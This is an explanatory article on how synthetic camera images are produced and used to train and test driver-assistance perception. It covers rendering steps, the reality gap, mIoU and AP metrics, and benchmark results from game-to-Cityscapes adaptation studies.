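# Synthetic camera images for developing and testing driver assistance: realism and transfer to the road

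## How synthetic camera images are made and where they differ from real ones

A synthetic camera image is a computer-generated substitute for a photograph from a vehicle's camera. Car makers, suppliers and university laboratories use these images to develop driver assistance functions, which warn the driver, brake or steer in certain situations while the driver remains in charge. Many of these functions use a camera behind the windscreen and a neural network that finds lanes, vehicles and people in the camera's images. Developers can use synthetic images to train the network and to test it, either alone or as part of the complete braking or steering function. In both cases, they need to know how far results from synthetic images carry over to the road.

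Song, He and colleagues (2023), in *Synthetic Datasets for Autonomous Driving*, traced the use of synthetic images back to the 1960s, when vision researchers tested algorithms on simple line drawings. The first public synthetic dataset for driving, FRIDA, appeared in 2010. It had 90 images of 18 urban road scenes, and most of the images showed fog. By 2016, SYNTHIA, a dataset made from a virtual city, had more than 213,000 images.

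### From the lens to the brake command

One driver assistance function, pedestrian emergency braking, applies the brakes when a collision with a person seems imminent and the driver does not react in time, according to *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025), a report by the American motoring association AAA. These systems typically use cameras, and some add radar, according to *Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking*, an older page from the US road safety agency NHTSA.

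The US federal test rule, eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, specifies speeds and distances for the manoeuvre. It covers cars built from September 2029, although *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) described its timing and final form as uncertain after litigation and a government freeze. In one of the tests, a car travels at a steady speed between 10 and 60 km/h while an adult mannequin walks into its path at 5 km/h, starting 4.0 m to the right. The controlled part of the run begins 4.0 seconds before the car would hit the mannequin without braking. At 50 km/h (13.9 m/s), the car is then 55.6 m from the collision point. The mannequin takes about 2.9 seconds to walk its 4.0 m. A car braking at 9 m/s², a hard stop on dry asphalt, needs 10.7 m to halt, so full braking must begin at least 0.8 seconds or so before the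 car would reach the collision point. This leaves roughly two seconds after the mannequin starts walking for everything the system must do before full braking.

In those two seconds, sunlight or headlamp light reflects off the pedestrian, and some of it passes through the air and the windscreen to the lens. The lens focuses it on the image sensor, a chip whose pixels turn light into voltages, and a converter turns the voltages into numbers. A processor turns the numbers into a colour image. The neural network finds the pedestrian in the image and adds them, with a position, to a list of objects. Planning software compares the pedestrian's path with the car's, and control software sends the brake command. A draft standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2025) divides camera models along the same lines: the world outside the camera, the lens, the imager, the digital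 signal processing, and a "sensor function" that outputs the object list. Some newer systems replace parts of the sequence with one learned mapping from images to commands, according to *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, a survey of 235 studies by Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026).

The pedestrian fills very little of the image at the start. *Soft Prototyping Camera Designs for Car Detection* (2019) modelled a sensor from commercial driver assistance systems, with 6-micron pixels, behind a lens of 6 mm focal length. On that sensor, the image of a person 1.75 m tall at 55.6 m is 0.19 mm high, or 31 pixels, and about 9 pixels wide at the shoulders. The US test requires at least 2,000 lux of ambient light by day but allows at most 0.2 lux at night, when the headlamps have to supply nearly all the light. A synthetic image has to reproduce these few pixels accurately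 to stand in for a real one.

### Why developers produce images instead of recording them

The most obvious reason to use synthetic images is that they come with labels. A network learns from images in which someone has marked what each region shows. Song and colleagues put the average price of labelling one segment by hand at 0.86 US dollars, with 15 to 30 segments in a typical image. That makes 13 to 26 dollars an image, or about 320,000 to 645,000 dollars for a set of 25,000. A renderer produces the labels along with the picture. *A system for generating complex physically accurate sensor images for automotive applications* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2019) describes a system in which the ray sent from the camera into the scene also returns the object's class, identity and distance, so the labels are exact to the pixel. Measuring distance in a real recording usually requires an extra instrument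 such as lidar.

Recorded traffic also consists mostly of routine driving. The most important case for emergency braking is a child running out between parked cars, but recording fleets hardly ever encounter it, and nobody can stage it with a real child. Lambertenghi and colleagues cited an estimate that a system would have to drive hundreds of millions of kilometres on the road to show with statistical confidence that its fatality rate is comparable to human drivers'. A change to the software can make new evidence necessary.

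Synthetic images can also repeat a scene exactly while changing only the weather. FRIDA pairs each clear view of a street with four foggy versions of the same view, so any difference in a network's output comes from the fog. Real photographs can't provide this comparison, because the cars would not stay in the same places while the fog changed. Song and colleagues conceded that synthetic data can initially cost more than photographing and labelling a single real image, and that the savings come with volume.

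### Image formation, step by step

*Camera simulation for robot simulation* (Elmquist, Serban and Negrut, 2022) compares a real camera with a renderer at each stage of producing an image, using the example of a small test vehicle that steers between traffic cones in an indoor laboratory. The account here follows that comparison from the scene to the stored file, with additions for road driving.

Rendering a synthetic image starts with a scene, in which every object needs a shape, usually a mesh of triangles, and a material that determines how its surface reflects light. Liu and colleagues had more than 200 buildings, 100 vehicles and 80 pedestrians in their database, converted from many sources, and had to rescale them to metres and relabel their parts. Eighty pedestrians represent little of the variation in how people look and dress. Liu and colleagues also had to add a special material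 for traffic signs, which reflect headlamp light back towards the car. Elmquist and colleagues modelled their laboratory by hand from photographs and only approximated the colour of the cones. They argued that matching every object to its real counterpart is intractable for whole environments, because even a small one may contain hundreds of objects.

The next step is to calculate the light, and there are two main ways to do it. Rasterisation projects each triangle onto the image and colours the pixels it covers, which is fast but needs separate approximations for reflections and indirect light. Ray tracing follows rays from the camera into the scene and on towards the lamps. With one ray per pixel, a pixel at the edge of a cone takes either the cone's colour or the floor's, so the edge looks jagged, whereas a real pixel averages over its area. Elmquist and colleagues used four rays per pixel.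 They could not model their laboratory's ceiling lights exactly, so they substituted 20 point lights. Most engines calculate only three colour values, but Liu and colleagues computed the full spectrum because lenses and colour filters affect each wavelength differently.

Air belongs to this step too. For fog, FRIDA's makers used Koschmieder's law, which gives the brightness L of an object at distance d as

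L = L₀ · e^(−kd) + A · (1 − e^(−kd)),

where L₀ is the object's own brightness, A the brightness of the fog and k its density. With k = 0.03 per metre, a fog with a visibility of about 100 m, only 22 per cent of a pedestrian's own light arrives from 50 m away, and the fog's grey makes up the rest. The law assumes even daylight. It leaves out the glare that headlamps produce in fog at night.

Game engines commonly use a pinhole camera model, in which light passes through a single point and straight lines stay straight. Real wide-angle car lenses bend straight lines and squeeze objects near the edge of the frame. Elmquist and colleagues fitted a radial distortion model to their camera and got within 1 per cent of the true distortion. Liu and colleagues traced rays through the individual glass elements of the lens, which also reproduces colour fringes and diffraction. CARLA, a widely used open-source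 driving simulator that runs on a game engine, adds lens effects to the finished image, which takes less computation. Its guide, *Cameras and sensors*, lists darkened borders, glow around intense lights, lens flare and blur for objects outside the focal range.

Exposure time affects how bright a moving object appears and how much it blurs. The comments in CARLA's *SceneCaptureSensor.cpp* (2026), the simulator's camera code, give an exposure time of about 0.1 milliseconds by day for a machine-vision camera and a cap of around 20 milliseconds at night. The code calculates exposure time in seconds as t = N² / 2^EV, where N is the lens's f-number and EV is the exposure value, a logarithmic measure of scene brightness. For an f/2 lens in full sun (EV 15), that gives 0.12 milliseconds. At EV 7 it gives 31 milliseconds, which the cap cuts to 20, and the camera raises its gain to compensate. When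 a car is travelling at 50 km/h, a post 10 m ahead and 3 m to the side blurs across about 8 of the sensor's 6-micron pixels in 20 milliseconds, but only 0.04 pixels in 0.1 milliseconds. A simulator with one fixed blur setting will be wrong either by day or by night.

Synthetic images often omit two more sensor properties. The first is the rolling shutter, which reads the image line by line. *SoK* (2024), a review of camera security in autonomous vehicles, describes it as common in CMOS sensors, the usual type today. The bottom of the image is captured slightly later than the top, so a pedestrian crossing close to the car appears to lean. A renderer that freezes the scene for each frame cannot reproduce this. The second is dynamic range, the ratio between the brightest and darkest signals a pixel can record in the same image. The sensor in *Soft Prototyping Camera Designs for Car Detection*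 has a linear range of 55 decibels, about 560 to 1, so it may not capture both oncoming headlamps and a dark coat.

Camera noise is hard to simulate realistically. Each pixel adds random errors independently, but the camera's later processing blends neighbouring pixels, so the noise in the finished image has a structure that independent random values lack. Elmquist and colleagues could not use the better noise models, partly because those models need the physical light level and their renderer supplied finished colour values.

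A camera's internal processing turns the sensor's raw readings into a picture. Each pixel sits behind one colour filter, commonly in a repeating red-green-green-blue mosaic. The processor estimates the two missing colours from neighbouring pixels (demosaicing), which softens edges. It then adjusts brightness, colour balance, contrast and noise, using methods that vary by manufacturer. Some automotive sensors use red and clear filters instead of the usual mosaic. Elmquist and colleagues found that off-the-shelf rendering engines often skip this processing. Their renderer produced perfectly balanced whites but their real camera did not, so they had to alter the rendered colours to match. Broad shifts in colour and shape affected their networks much more than noise or demosaicing did.

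The last step is compression, where JPEG discards fine detail to save space and PNG keeps everything. Unity's *What is an RGB camera?* describes a simulated camera, running on the Unity game engine, that outputs uncompressed images unless the user turns compression on. If the real recordings were compressed with JPEG and the rendered images were not, the two sets differ in a way unrelated to the streets or people they show.

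A developer can also skip images. ISO's draft distinguishes four kinds of sensor model, and only the physical kind tries to model how the sensor works and, usually, its components. A statistical model draws its output from measured data. An "ideal" model gives the true position of every object in the field of view, including objects hidden behind others. A phenomenological model starts from that output and removes, for example, objects that are hidden or obscured by fog. The ideal model assumes perfect perception, so it suits work on planning and braking logic but can't test whether a camera would detect a pedestrian.

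### Ways of producing the images

Game-engine rendering is the most common method. Song and colleagues described how researchers in 2016 extracted 25,000 labelled street images from the game *Grand Theft Auto V* by intercepting the commands between the game and the graphics hardware, and how CARLA followed in 2018. Game engines run fast enough for a simulated drive, but they rely on the approximations above. Physically based ray tracing, the method of Liu and colleagues, simulates light from its source to the pixel. It suits questions about camera design, such as whether smaller pixels extend the range at which a network detects people. It takes far more computation per image, and accurate lighting does not correct a crude 3D model of a person.

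Image translation uses a learned model to change the look of a rendered picture while keeping its content. *CARLA2Real* (2024) does this for CARLA's frames, with existing real datasets as the target style. The model can correct colours and textures across the whole picture without anyone having to model them, but it can also alter things that should stay the same. For example, a pedestrian may partly merge with a hedge in the translated picture but still be labelled "pedestrian".

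Neural reconstruction begins with a recorded drive. In Gaussian splatting, a common technique, an algorithm represents the street as many soft, coloured blobs in space and adjusts them until pictures of the blobs match the recorded frames. It can then draw the street from a viewpoint the car never occupied. *Unified Sensor Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2026) adds a model of the rolling shutter to this technique. The results look close to photographs near the original path and get worse with distance from it. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026), from the chip maker's research group, starts from the difficulty of extending a reconstruction beyond the recorded corridor or showing the same place under substantially different conditions.

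OmniDreams is a generative model that learned what traffic looks like from about 21,000 hours of driving video from 15 countries and can produce new video. Its inputs are a starting image, a text that sets weather and light, a drawing of lane lines and boxes for the road users, and a memory of the frames so far. It can produce a snowstorm that nobody recorded. However, it does not calculate the physics of the scene, so a person at 55 m in headlamp light looks however the training video makes likely.

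| Method | Source of the scene | Source of the look | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game-engine rendering | 3D models, placed by hand or script | Fast approximations of light | Exact |
| Physically based ray tracing | 3D models | Simulated light, lens and sensor | Exact |
| Image translation | An existing rendered image | A model trained on real photographs | From the rendered image; wrong where content changes |
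| Neural reconstruction | A recorded drive | The same recording | From annotations of the recording |
| Generative model | Boxes, map and text | Patterns in training video | The input boxes; right only where the output matches them |

### Training, testing and the closed loop

Synthetic images have to meet different requirements in training and testing. Training images are suitable if they improve the network's performance on real images, even if they don't look real themselves. Domain randomisation deliberately varies textures, light and layout far beyond what is plausible, so that real images fall somewhere inside the range. In testing, the network's weights stay fixed, and the images are suitable if the system under test, whether a network or a complete driving function, behaves on the synthetic scene as it would in the real one, mistakes included. Elmquist and colleagues drew this distinction,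 noting that randomisation relies on the network to cope with an inaccurate simulator, whereas a simulator for testing should predict real behaviour even for a network with narrow abilities.

Tests also differ in whether the system's actions affect the images it receives next. In open-loop testing, the network runs on a fixed series of images, so detecting a pedestrian half a second late does not change the next image. In closed-loop testing, the network's output controls a simulated car. When the car brakes, its nose dips and the pedestrian takes up a different part of the frame, so the simulator has to draw a new view. A plain recording cannot supply that view because the recorded car moved differently. The choice between open-loop and closed-loop testing affects results. Lambertenghi and colleagues pointed to studies in which offline and online evaluation disagreed about which inputs cause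 failures.

### Naming and scoring the differences

Lambertenghi and colleagues use "reality gap" for any discrepancy between something simulated and its real counterpart, from the pixels in an image to the braking of the car. "Domain gap" is a narrower term for the difference between two sets of images, which usually shows up as a loss of accuracy when a network trained on one set runs on the other. Two sets of real photographs from different countries also have a domain gap.

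*Self-Supervised Real-to-Sim Scene Generation* (2020) splits the domain gap into an appearance gap and a content gap. The appearance gap covers differences in texture, colour, lighting and reflectance, such as a simulated jacket that shines like plastic. The content gap covers differences in the number of objects and their class, placement, pose and scale. A simulated city in which every pedestrian is an upright adult at a crossing, and none pushes a bicycle, has a content gap even if each one looks realistic. The content gap is harder to measure because counting what real images show requires labelling them, and the expense of labelling is one reason to use simulation.

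One of the two scores researchers usually use to express the loss of accuracy is mean intersection over union (mIoU), which applies to networks that assign a class to every pixel. For each class, they divide the number of correctly labelled pixels by the number that either the network or the true label assigns to that class, then average the results over the classes. In an image of 1,000 pixels, 50 of them pedestrian, a network might mark 40 as pedestrian, 30 of them correctly. The union is the 30 correct pixels, the 10 wrongly marked and the 20 missed, so the pedestrian score is 30/60 = 0.50. The background score is 940/970 = 0.97, and the mIoU is 0.73. Simple pixel accuracy would be 97 per cent, even though the network missed two fifths of the pedestrian.

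Average precision (AP) is used to evaluate networks that draw boxes around objects and give each box a confidence value. A box counts as correct if it overlaps a true one enough, often with an intersection over union of at least 0.5. Suppose the test images contain four pedestrians and the network returns five boxes which, in order of confidence, are right, right, wrong, right and wrong. The share of boxes so far that were right is 1/1 at the first correct box, 2/2 at the second and 3/4 at the third. The network misses the fourth pedestrian, which contributes zero, so AP is (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0) / 4 = 0.69. Benchmarks differ in the overlap they require and in how they smooth the precision-recall curve, so AP figures from two studies may not be comparable. Because AP pools near and far objects, a detector can have a respectable AP and still fail at 55 m, where the braking test begins, which is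 why Liu and colleagues plotted AP against distance.

### Two kinds of wrong verdict

For testing, the gap matters when it changes the verdict. Lambertenghi and colleagues separate false confidence, a simulated pass where the real system fails, from false alarms, simulated failures that do not occur in reality. (The US braking rule's "false activation" is something else, a real car that brakes needlessly, for instance when it drives over a steel plate.)

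Suppose a developer simulates 1,000 pedestrian scenes, in 20 of which the real car would hit the person. The simulator shows 15 of those collisions and misses 5. It also shows collisions in 49 of the 980 harmless scenes. Simulation and reality agree in 94.6 per cent of cases, but that figure does not distinguish false collisions from missed ones. The false collisions waste money, because engineers spend time investigating them or, worse, change braking software that had nothing wrong with it. Engineers can identify them by running the 64 scenes with simulated collisions on a test track. The 5 missed collisions put people at risk, because they are among 936 passes that nobody has a reason to repeat, and they come to light on the road.

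Little has been documented about how often a difference in the images leads to either error. Of the 235 studies in the survey by Lambertenghi and colleagues, 94 per cent reported some measurement of the gap or validation of a remedy. Only 61 reported metrics from more than one of the four categories that would have to match (sensor and perception data, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes). Reporting several kinds of metric does not by itself show that a given discrepancy in the image caused a given change in the verdict.

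## Training on synthetic images and testing on real ones

Researchers evaluate synthetic training images by training copies of one network on different images and testing every copy on the same real photographs. One copy trains only on synthetic images and another only on real ones, and the gap between their scores shows how much performance is lost without labelled real images. Often a third copy trains on both kinds, either mixed in every batch or with synthetic images first and real ones afterwards, which is called fine-tuning.

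*Exploring the Benefits of Vision Foundation Models for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2024) calls the copy of the network trained only on synthetic images the "baseline" (other papers call it "source-only") and the copy trained on labelled real images the "oracle". The oracle's score serves as a practical upper limit, although networks trained on a mixture of synthetic and real images sometimes beat it.

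### The first experiments, 2016 to 2018

Richter, Vineet and colleagues (2016), in *Playing for Data*, produced the 24,966 street images from *Grand Theft Auto V* now usually called GTA5. An annotator could label a patch of an image with one click, and because the game reuses its shapes and textures, the software copied that label to other images showing the same surface. Labelling the whole set took 49 hours, or about 7 seconds an image, compared with 90 minutes an image for careful labelling of Cityscapes, a set of street photographs from 50 cities in and around Germany.

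Richter and colleagues tested the game images on CamVid, a set of photographs from Cambridge with 367 images for training and 233 for testing. A network trained on the real images scored 65.0 mIoU, and one trained on the game images alone scored 43.6. Training on both raised the score to 68.9. A network trained on the game images and only a third of the real training images, about 120, scored 65.2.

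They repeated the experiment on KITTI, a dataset from Karlsruhe, with only 100 real training images. The mixture raised the score from 59.0 to 61.6. Almost all of the gain came from pedestrians, whose score rose from 1.0 to 29.7. Changes in the other ten classes roughly cancelled out, though the score for cyclists fell from 27.9 to 22.6.

Ros, Sellart and colleagues (2016), in *The SYNTHIA Dataset*, trained two networks on 13,400 images from their virtual city and tested them on four real datasets, each with only 200 or 300 training images. One network did better on two of the four when trained on SYNTHIA alone than when trained on the real images. Adding SYNTHIA to the real images raised that network's average on each dataset, by 19 points on CamVid but by only 0.1 on a set from Chicago.

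Those averages are per-class accuracies, the share of each class's pixels that the network labels correctly. Unlike mIoU, they do not penalise a network for marking too many pixels as "pedestrian". The share of all pixels labelled correctly fell by 1.5 to 4.5 points on three of the four datasets, which could happen if the network now labelled too many pixels as people and cars. Ros and colleagues suspected that the network's design caused the drop but left the question open. They had shrunk every image to 180 by 120 pixels to save time and memory. At that size, a pedestrian 55 m from SYNTHIA's camera is about 2 pixels tall, so the results do not show how well the network would recognise pedestrians at the distances where emergency braking has to start.

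Johnson-Roberson, Barto and colleagues (2016), in *Driving in the Matrix*, also used *Grand Theft Auto V* to train car detectors. They trained three detectors on 10,000, 50,000 and 200,000 game images and a fourth on the 2,975 real training images of Cityscapes, then tested all four on 7,481 images from KITTI, which was not used in training. For cars of moderate difficulty, AP was 0.38, 0.50 and 0.53 for the game-trained detectors and 0.43 for the real-trained one. The two larger game sets gave better results than Cityscapes, but 10,000 game images gave worse results than 2,975 real ones, and going from 50,000 to 200,000 added little. The researchers concluded that a network learns less from a single synthetic image than from a single real one, because light, colour and texture vary more in the real world.

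Wrenninge and Unger (2018), in *Synscapes*, were able to compare several synthetic sets. Their own has 25,000 images, produced with physically based ray tracing, and each shows a newly generated street. They trained the same networks with the same settings on Synscapes, GTA5 and SYNTHIA and tested them on Cityscapes. These are the mIoU scores for one of the networks, DeepLab v3+:

| Training images | Synthetic images only | Then fine-tuned on Cityscapes |
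|---|---|---|
| Synscapes | 50.35 | 78.85 |
| GTA5 | 32.20 | 77.57 |
| SYNTHIA | 32.73 | 77.45 |
| None (Cityscapes only) | – | 76.56 |

Without real images, training on Synscapes gave a score about 18 points higher than training on the other two synthetic sets, but after fine-tuning its lead was less than 1.5 points. Even the gain over the network trained on Cityscapes alone is doubtful, because the extra images may only have made up for a less thorough training run. DeepLab's developers had released their own version, trained on Cityscapes without any of these synthetic sets, and it scored 78.79 when Wrenninge and Unger tested it. A second network, FRRN, gained more, rising from 68.27 to 74.52 with Synscapes.

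Later synthetic sets are often larger. Song and colleagues list VEIS, with 61,305 frames from the Unity engine, and IDDA, with about a million from CARLA. Virtual KITTI is a small set that recreates some of KITTI's real drives.

### The game-to-Cityscapes benchmark

GTA5 and Cityscapes became a standard pair. Researchers train a network on the 24,966 labelled game images and test it on the 500 photographs in the Cityscapes validation set, scoring 19 classes by mIoU. Some methods may also use the 2,975 Cityscapes training photographs without their labels. The table combines scores collected in *Structured prototype regularization for synthetic-to-real driving scene parsing* (2026), *VFM-UDA++* (Englert and Dubbelman, 2025) and *Spectral Invariant Fusion and Refinement for Domain Generalized Semantic Segmentation* (Bai, Zhuge and colleagues, 2026).

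| Year | Method | Cityscapes training images used | mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | DeepLab, game images only | None | 37.1 |
| 2019 | PatchAlign | Without labels | 46.5 |
| 2021 | ProDA | Without labels | 57.5 |
| 2022 | DAFormer | Without labels | 68.3 |
| 2023 | MIC | Without labels | 75.9 |
| 2025 | DINOv2-L, game images only | None | 71.8 |
| 2025 | VFM-UDA++ | Without labels | 79.8 |
| 2026 | SIFR | None | 71.3 |
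| 2025 | DINOv2-L, real images only | With labels | 85.0 |

An average score can rise while the scores for the classes that matter most for braking fall. PatchAlign beat the 2017 baseline by 9.4 points on average, and about two thirds of that gain came from road (53.8 to 92.3), sidewalk (15.6 to 51.9) and cars (44.1 to 84.3). The score for people fell from 59.4 to 58.6 and the score for riders from 35.3 to 27.2, so the method brought no improvement for pedestrian emergency braking.

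The rise from 37 to about 80 has several overlapping causes. Researchers varied the game images more widely, also trained networks on unlabelled photographs, and switched to much larger networks already trained on huge photo collections.

### Domain randomisation

Domain randomisation needs no images from the place where the network will be used. In this benchmark it usually means repainting a game image with the colours and textures of an unrelated picture while keeping the labels the same. A network that sees the same street in dozens of styles is less likely to rely on the look of one game. *Evaluation of Randomization through Style Transfer for Enhanced Domain Generalization* (2026) applies this method to the benchmark and adds two real test sets, BDD100K from the United States and Mapillary Vistas from around the world. Researchers can also randomise camera effects such as blur and noise.

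Bai and colleagues list DRPC, a randomisation method from 2019, at 37.4 on Cityscapes, and TLDR, a 2023 method that varies textures, at 47.6. Both used networks from the ResNet family, a standard design since 2015. DRPC scored no better than the plain DeepLab network in the table above, which used no randomisation, so scores from different networks are weak evidence of a method's worth. On ResNet networks, randomisation seems to have added about ten points over four years. ProDA, which also used a ResNet but had access to unlabelled Cityscapes photographs, scored another ten points higher.

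### Adaptation with unlabelled real images

Test fleets record photographs cheaply, and the labels are the expensive part. Adaptation methods make use of the unlabelled photographs, mostly through pseudo-labelling. Englert, Kerssies and Dubbelman (2025), in *What is the Added Value of UDA in the VFM Era?*, describe the simplest version in three steps:

1. The network trains on the labelled synthetic images.
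2. Its weights are then fixed, and it labels the real photographs. For every pixel, the class with the highest probability becomes the "pseudo-label".
3. A new network trains on the synthetic images with their true labels and on the photographs with their pseudo-labels.

The weakness is in the second step. If the first network mistakes a pedestrian with an umbrella for a pole, the new network learns to make the same mistake.

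Newer methods update the pseudo-labels throughout training. They keep two copies of the network, a student and a teacher. The student learns in the ordinary way, and after each training step the teacher moves a small distance towards the student:

teacher ← 0.99 · teacher + 0.01 · student.

The teacher is an average of many recent versions of the student, so its labels fluctuate less. It labels a photograph, and the student has to produce the same labels from a harder version of it. MIC, for example, blanks out 70 per cent of the image's patches, so the student has to infer the hidden parts from their surroundings.

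Most methods also check how confident the teacher is, often with a probability threshold of 0.968. A patch of road to which the teacher gives a probability of 0.98 passes, while the legs of a distant pedestrian might fail, with perhaps 0.55 for "person" and 0.30 for "rider". Some methods ignore the pixels that fail. Englert, Kerssies and Dubbelman describe another method, which weights the whole photograph by the share of pixels that pass, so a photograph where 70 per cent pass gets a weight of 0.7.

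When a method ignores the pixels the teacher is unsure about, the student trains mostly on what the teacher already recognises. Cheon, Balasubramanian and Rameau (2026), in *Dual-Foundation Models for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, tried to avoid this with SAM, a model that outlines objects without naming them. If all the confident pixels inside an outline have the same label, the whole object receives it, including the parts the teacher was unsure about. They also used a second pretrained model, DINOv3, to compute a reference point for each class that an unstable teacher cannot shift. Together the changes added 1.3 points to the result of a strong adaptation method.

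Englert and Dubbelman give the clearest measure of how much adaptation contributes, because they kept the main network the same. DINOv2-L scored 71.8 when trained on the game images alone, 79.8 when also adapted with unlabelled photographs, and 85.0 when trained on real labels. Adaptation thus closed 8 points of the 13-point gap.

### Large pretrained models

Vision foundation models are large networks that have learned general visual features from huge collections of images. DINOv2 learned from photographs without labels, and CLIP learned from pictures paired with text. Developers train such a model further on the driving task.

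Englert and Dubbelman measured the effect of pretraining by changing it and keeping everything else the same. They trained networks of the same size with the same adaptation method on three synthetic datasets and five sets of unlabelled real images. A network pretrained on ImageNet, the standard collection of about a million labelled photographs, scored 72.5 on Cityscapes, and one pretrained with DINOv2 scored 79.1. The difference was larger on WildDash2, a varied set of driving scenes not used in training, where the scores were 58.6 and 68.0.

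These models have also raised the scores of networks trained without any Cityscapes images. In Bai and colleagues' comparison, the best ResNet method scored 49.5, and the methods built on foundation models scored between 60 and 71. Their method, SIFR, keeps CLIP and DINOv2 frozen and trains additional layers that suppress the parts of the signal most affected by lighting and style. It scored 71.30, compared with 71.24 for the best method of 2025. In *Hierarchical Prompt Injector for Domain Generalization Segmentation*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) guide the network with written descriptions of object parts, such as the round helmet above a rider's handlebars, and report 70.62 for training on synthetic images and testing on real ones. The DINOv2-L network reached 71.8 with no special method. Network sizes and image sizes differ between these studies, but most of the gain seems to come from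 the pretrained model.

More varied synthetic images also help. Englert, Kerssies and Dubbelman report 79.7 for DINOv2-L trained on three synthetic datasets and no Cityscapes images, 8 points more than with the game images alone. Adaptation gave the same gain, but the two gains largely overlap. Adaptation added only 2 points with the stronger synthetic data, and nothing when the labelled source images were real and varied.

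### Adding synthetic images to real ones

Car makers normally have some labelled photographs, so it matters how much synthetic images add to them. Englert, Kerssies and Dubbelman tested this with a sixteenth of the Cityscapes labels, about 186 images. Their network scored 85 when trained on these labelled images, the remaining photographs without labels, and synthetic images. This matched the score from training on all 2,975 labelled images. Labelling takes 90 minutes an image, so this saves more than 4,000 hours. The synthetic images account for only part of the result, since the same network scored 83.5 when trained on the same photographs without them.

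Özeren and Bhowmick (2025), in *Evaluating the Impact of Synthetic Data on Object Detection Tasks*, studied mixtures for detecting cars and pedestrians. They trained seven camera detectors from random starting weights, on these images:

- 6,000 synthetic images
- 6,000 KITTI images, alone or with 2,000, 4,000 or 6,000 synthetic ones
- 6,000 BDD100K images, alone or with 6,000 synthetic ones

The detector trained only on synthetic images did poorly on KITTI. Adding synthetic images to the KITTI training images improved the result on KITTI, and adding more improved it further. On BDD100K, which has more varied weather and streets, the detector trained only on synthetic images did slightly better than the one trained on KITTI, so real images from a different place can prepare a detector as poorly as synthetic ones.

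Özeren and Bhowmick ran a similar experiment with lidar, using 4,000 frames from each source to train detectors that place 3D boxes. Synthetic data lowered the score when the test frames came from the same real dataset as the training frames. It helped in one case where the real datasets differed, improving the KITTI score of a detector trained on the German dataset A2D2. They conclude that the lidar results follow the same trend as the camera results, but their measurements contradict this. They suggest that synthetic point clouds have distinct patterns that pull the detector away from those of the real sensor.

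The camera result may simply reflect more images and longer training. The best mixtures contained 12,000 images and the purely real sets 6,000. All detectors trained for 50 passes through their data, so those trained on the mixtures also took twice as many training steps. Separating the value of synthetic images from the value of more images would require a detector trained on 12,000 real ones. BDD100K is large enough for that, but the study used only a random 6,000 of its images. Both researchers work for the company that produced the synthetic data.

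### Image counts, labels and scene content

Unequal numbers of images affect the older results as well. In *Driving in the Matrix*, the detector trained on game images that outperformed the one trained on Cityscapes had seen at least 17 times as many images. This can be a fair comparison for a developer, since game images cost little to produce, but it does not show that the images are realistic.

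Differences in labelling are harder to spot. SYNTHIA has no labels for terrain, trucks or trains, so a network trained on it scores zero for all three on Cityscapes, however lifelike the images are. Leaving those classes out would raise SYNTHIA's average in Wrenninge and Unger's comparison from 32.7 to 38.9. Cheon and colleagues use a version of SYNTHIA with 9,400 images that covers 16 of the 19 classes, which is one reason SYNTHIA and GTA5 results are not directly comparable.

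Labelling can also put the network trained on real images at a disadvantage. Johnson-Roberson and colleagues derived their Cityscapes boxes from coarse outlines, whereas their software fitted the game boxes to the pixels of each car. They counted a detection as correct only if it overlapped the true box by at least 0.7. If a car measures 60 by 40 pixels and a detector has learned to draw boxes five pixels too tight on every side, the overlap is 1,500/2,400, or 0.63, and the car counts as missed even though the detector found it.

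Even two sets of real photographs may follow different labelling rules. Englert and Dubbelman trained a network on several labelled real datasets, excluding Cityscapes. It scored 83.0 on Cityscapes, compared with 85.0 for a network trained on Cityscapes itself. They attribute part of this difference to inconsistent labels, and found cases where their network's output looked more accurate than the official labels. A network trained on synthetic images that scores 80 may therefore be closer to its realistic limit than the gap to 85 suggests.

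An advantage that comes from scene content can be mistaken for an effect of realism. Wrenninge and Unger took their results as strong evidence that realistic rendering matters. But they had also modelled Synscapes on Cityscapes, with the same 19 classes and similar streets, and given every image its own scene. GTA5 covers the same 19 classes, but its images all come from one game world. SYNTHIA's images come from one virtual city, and it lacks three of the classes. When Wrenninge and Unger trained a detector on Synscapes and tested it on KITTI, its AP was 0.24, against 0.72 for a KITTI-trained one, which they attributed to having designed the set with Cityscapes in mind. In *Driving in the Matrix*, the game images had a similar number of cars per image to KITTI, which may have helped the game-trained detectors.

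One way to allow for content is to test on a third dataset that neither network has trained on. Bai and colleagues trained SIFR once on GTA5 and once on Cityscapes. On BDD100K the game-trained network scored 62.5 and the real-trained one 67.6, and on Mapillary they scored 72.0 and 78.5. The real-trained network was better by 5 to 6.5 points, although it had only about an eighth as many training images. On Cityscapes the gap was 13 points, but there the real-trained network also benefits from having trained on images from the same camera and the same kind of street.

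All of these results are limited because Cityscapes and KITTI consist of daytime images. When trained on real Cityscapes images, SIFR scored 83.7 in fog but only 57.9 at night on a dataset of bad-weather photographs. A high score on Cityscapes or KITTI is therefore no evidence that a network will detect a pedestrian in the part of the US braking test that is run in the dark.

### What training results leave open about testing

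A training experiment ends with a score on real images. Training on synthetic images with obvious faults can still produce a good score, because the network may ignore the faults or unlearn their effects when it trains on real images afterwards. When engineers test a frozen model on synthetic images, the same faults can cause false alarms.

Wrenninge and Unger also ran the reverse experiment, testing the released DeepLab network, trained on Cityscapes, on the synthetic images. It scored 78.8 on Cityscapes, 63.6 on Synscapes, 45.8 on GTA5 and 23.9 on SYNTHIA. GTA5 and SYNTHIA had been almost equally useful for training, but their test scores were 22 points apart, partly because of the missing classes. The missing classes do not affect the scores for people. Training on SYNTHIA gave a better score on real people than training on GTA5 (66.0 against 58.5), but the network trained on Cityscapes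 recognised people better in GTA5 than in SYNTHIA (71.8 against 54.3), so a developer who chose test images by their value in training would have chosen the wrong set.

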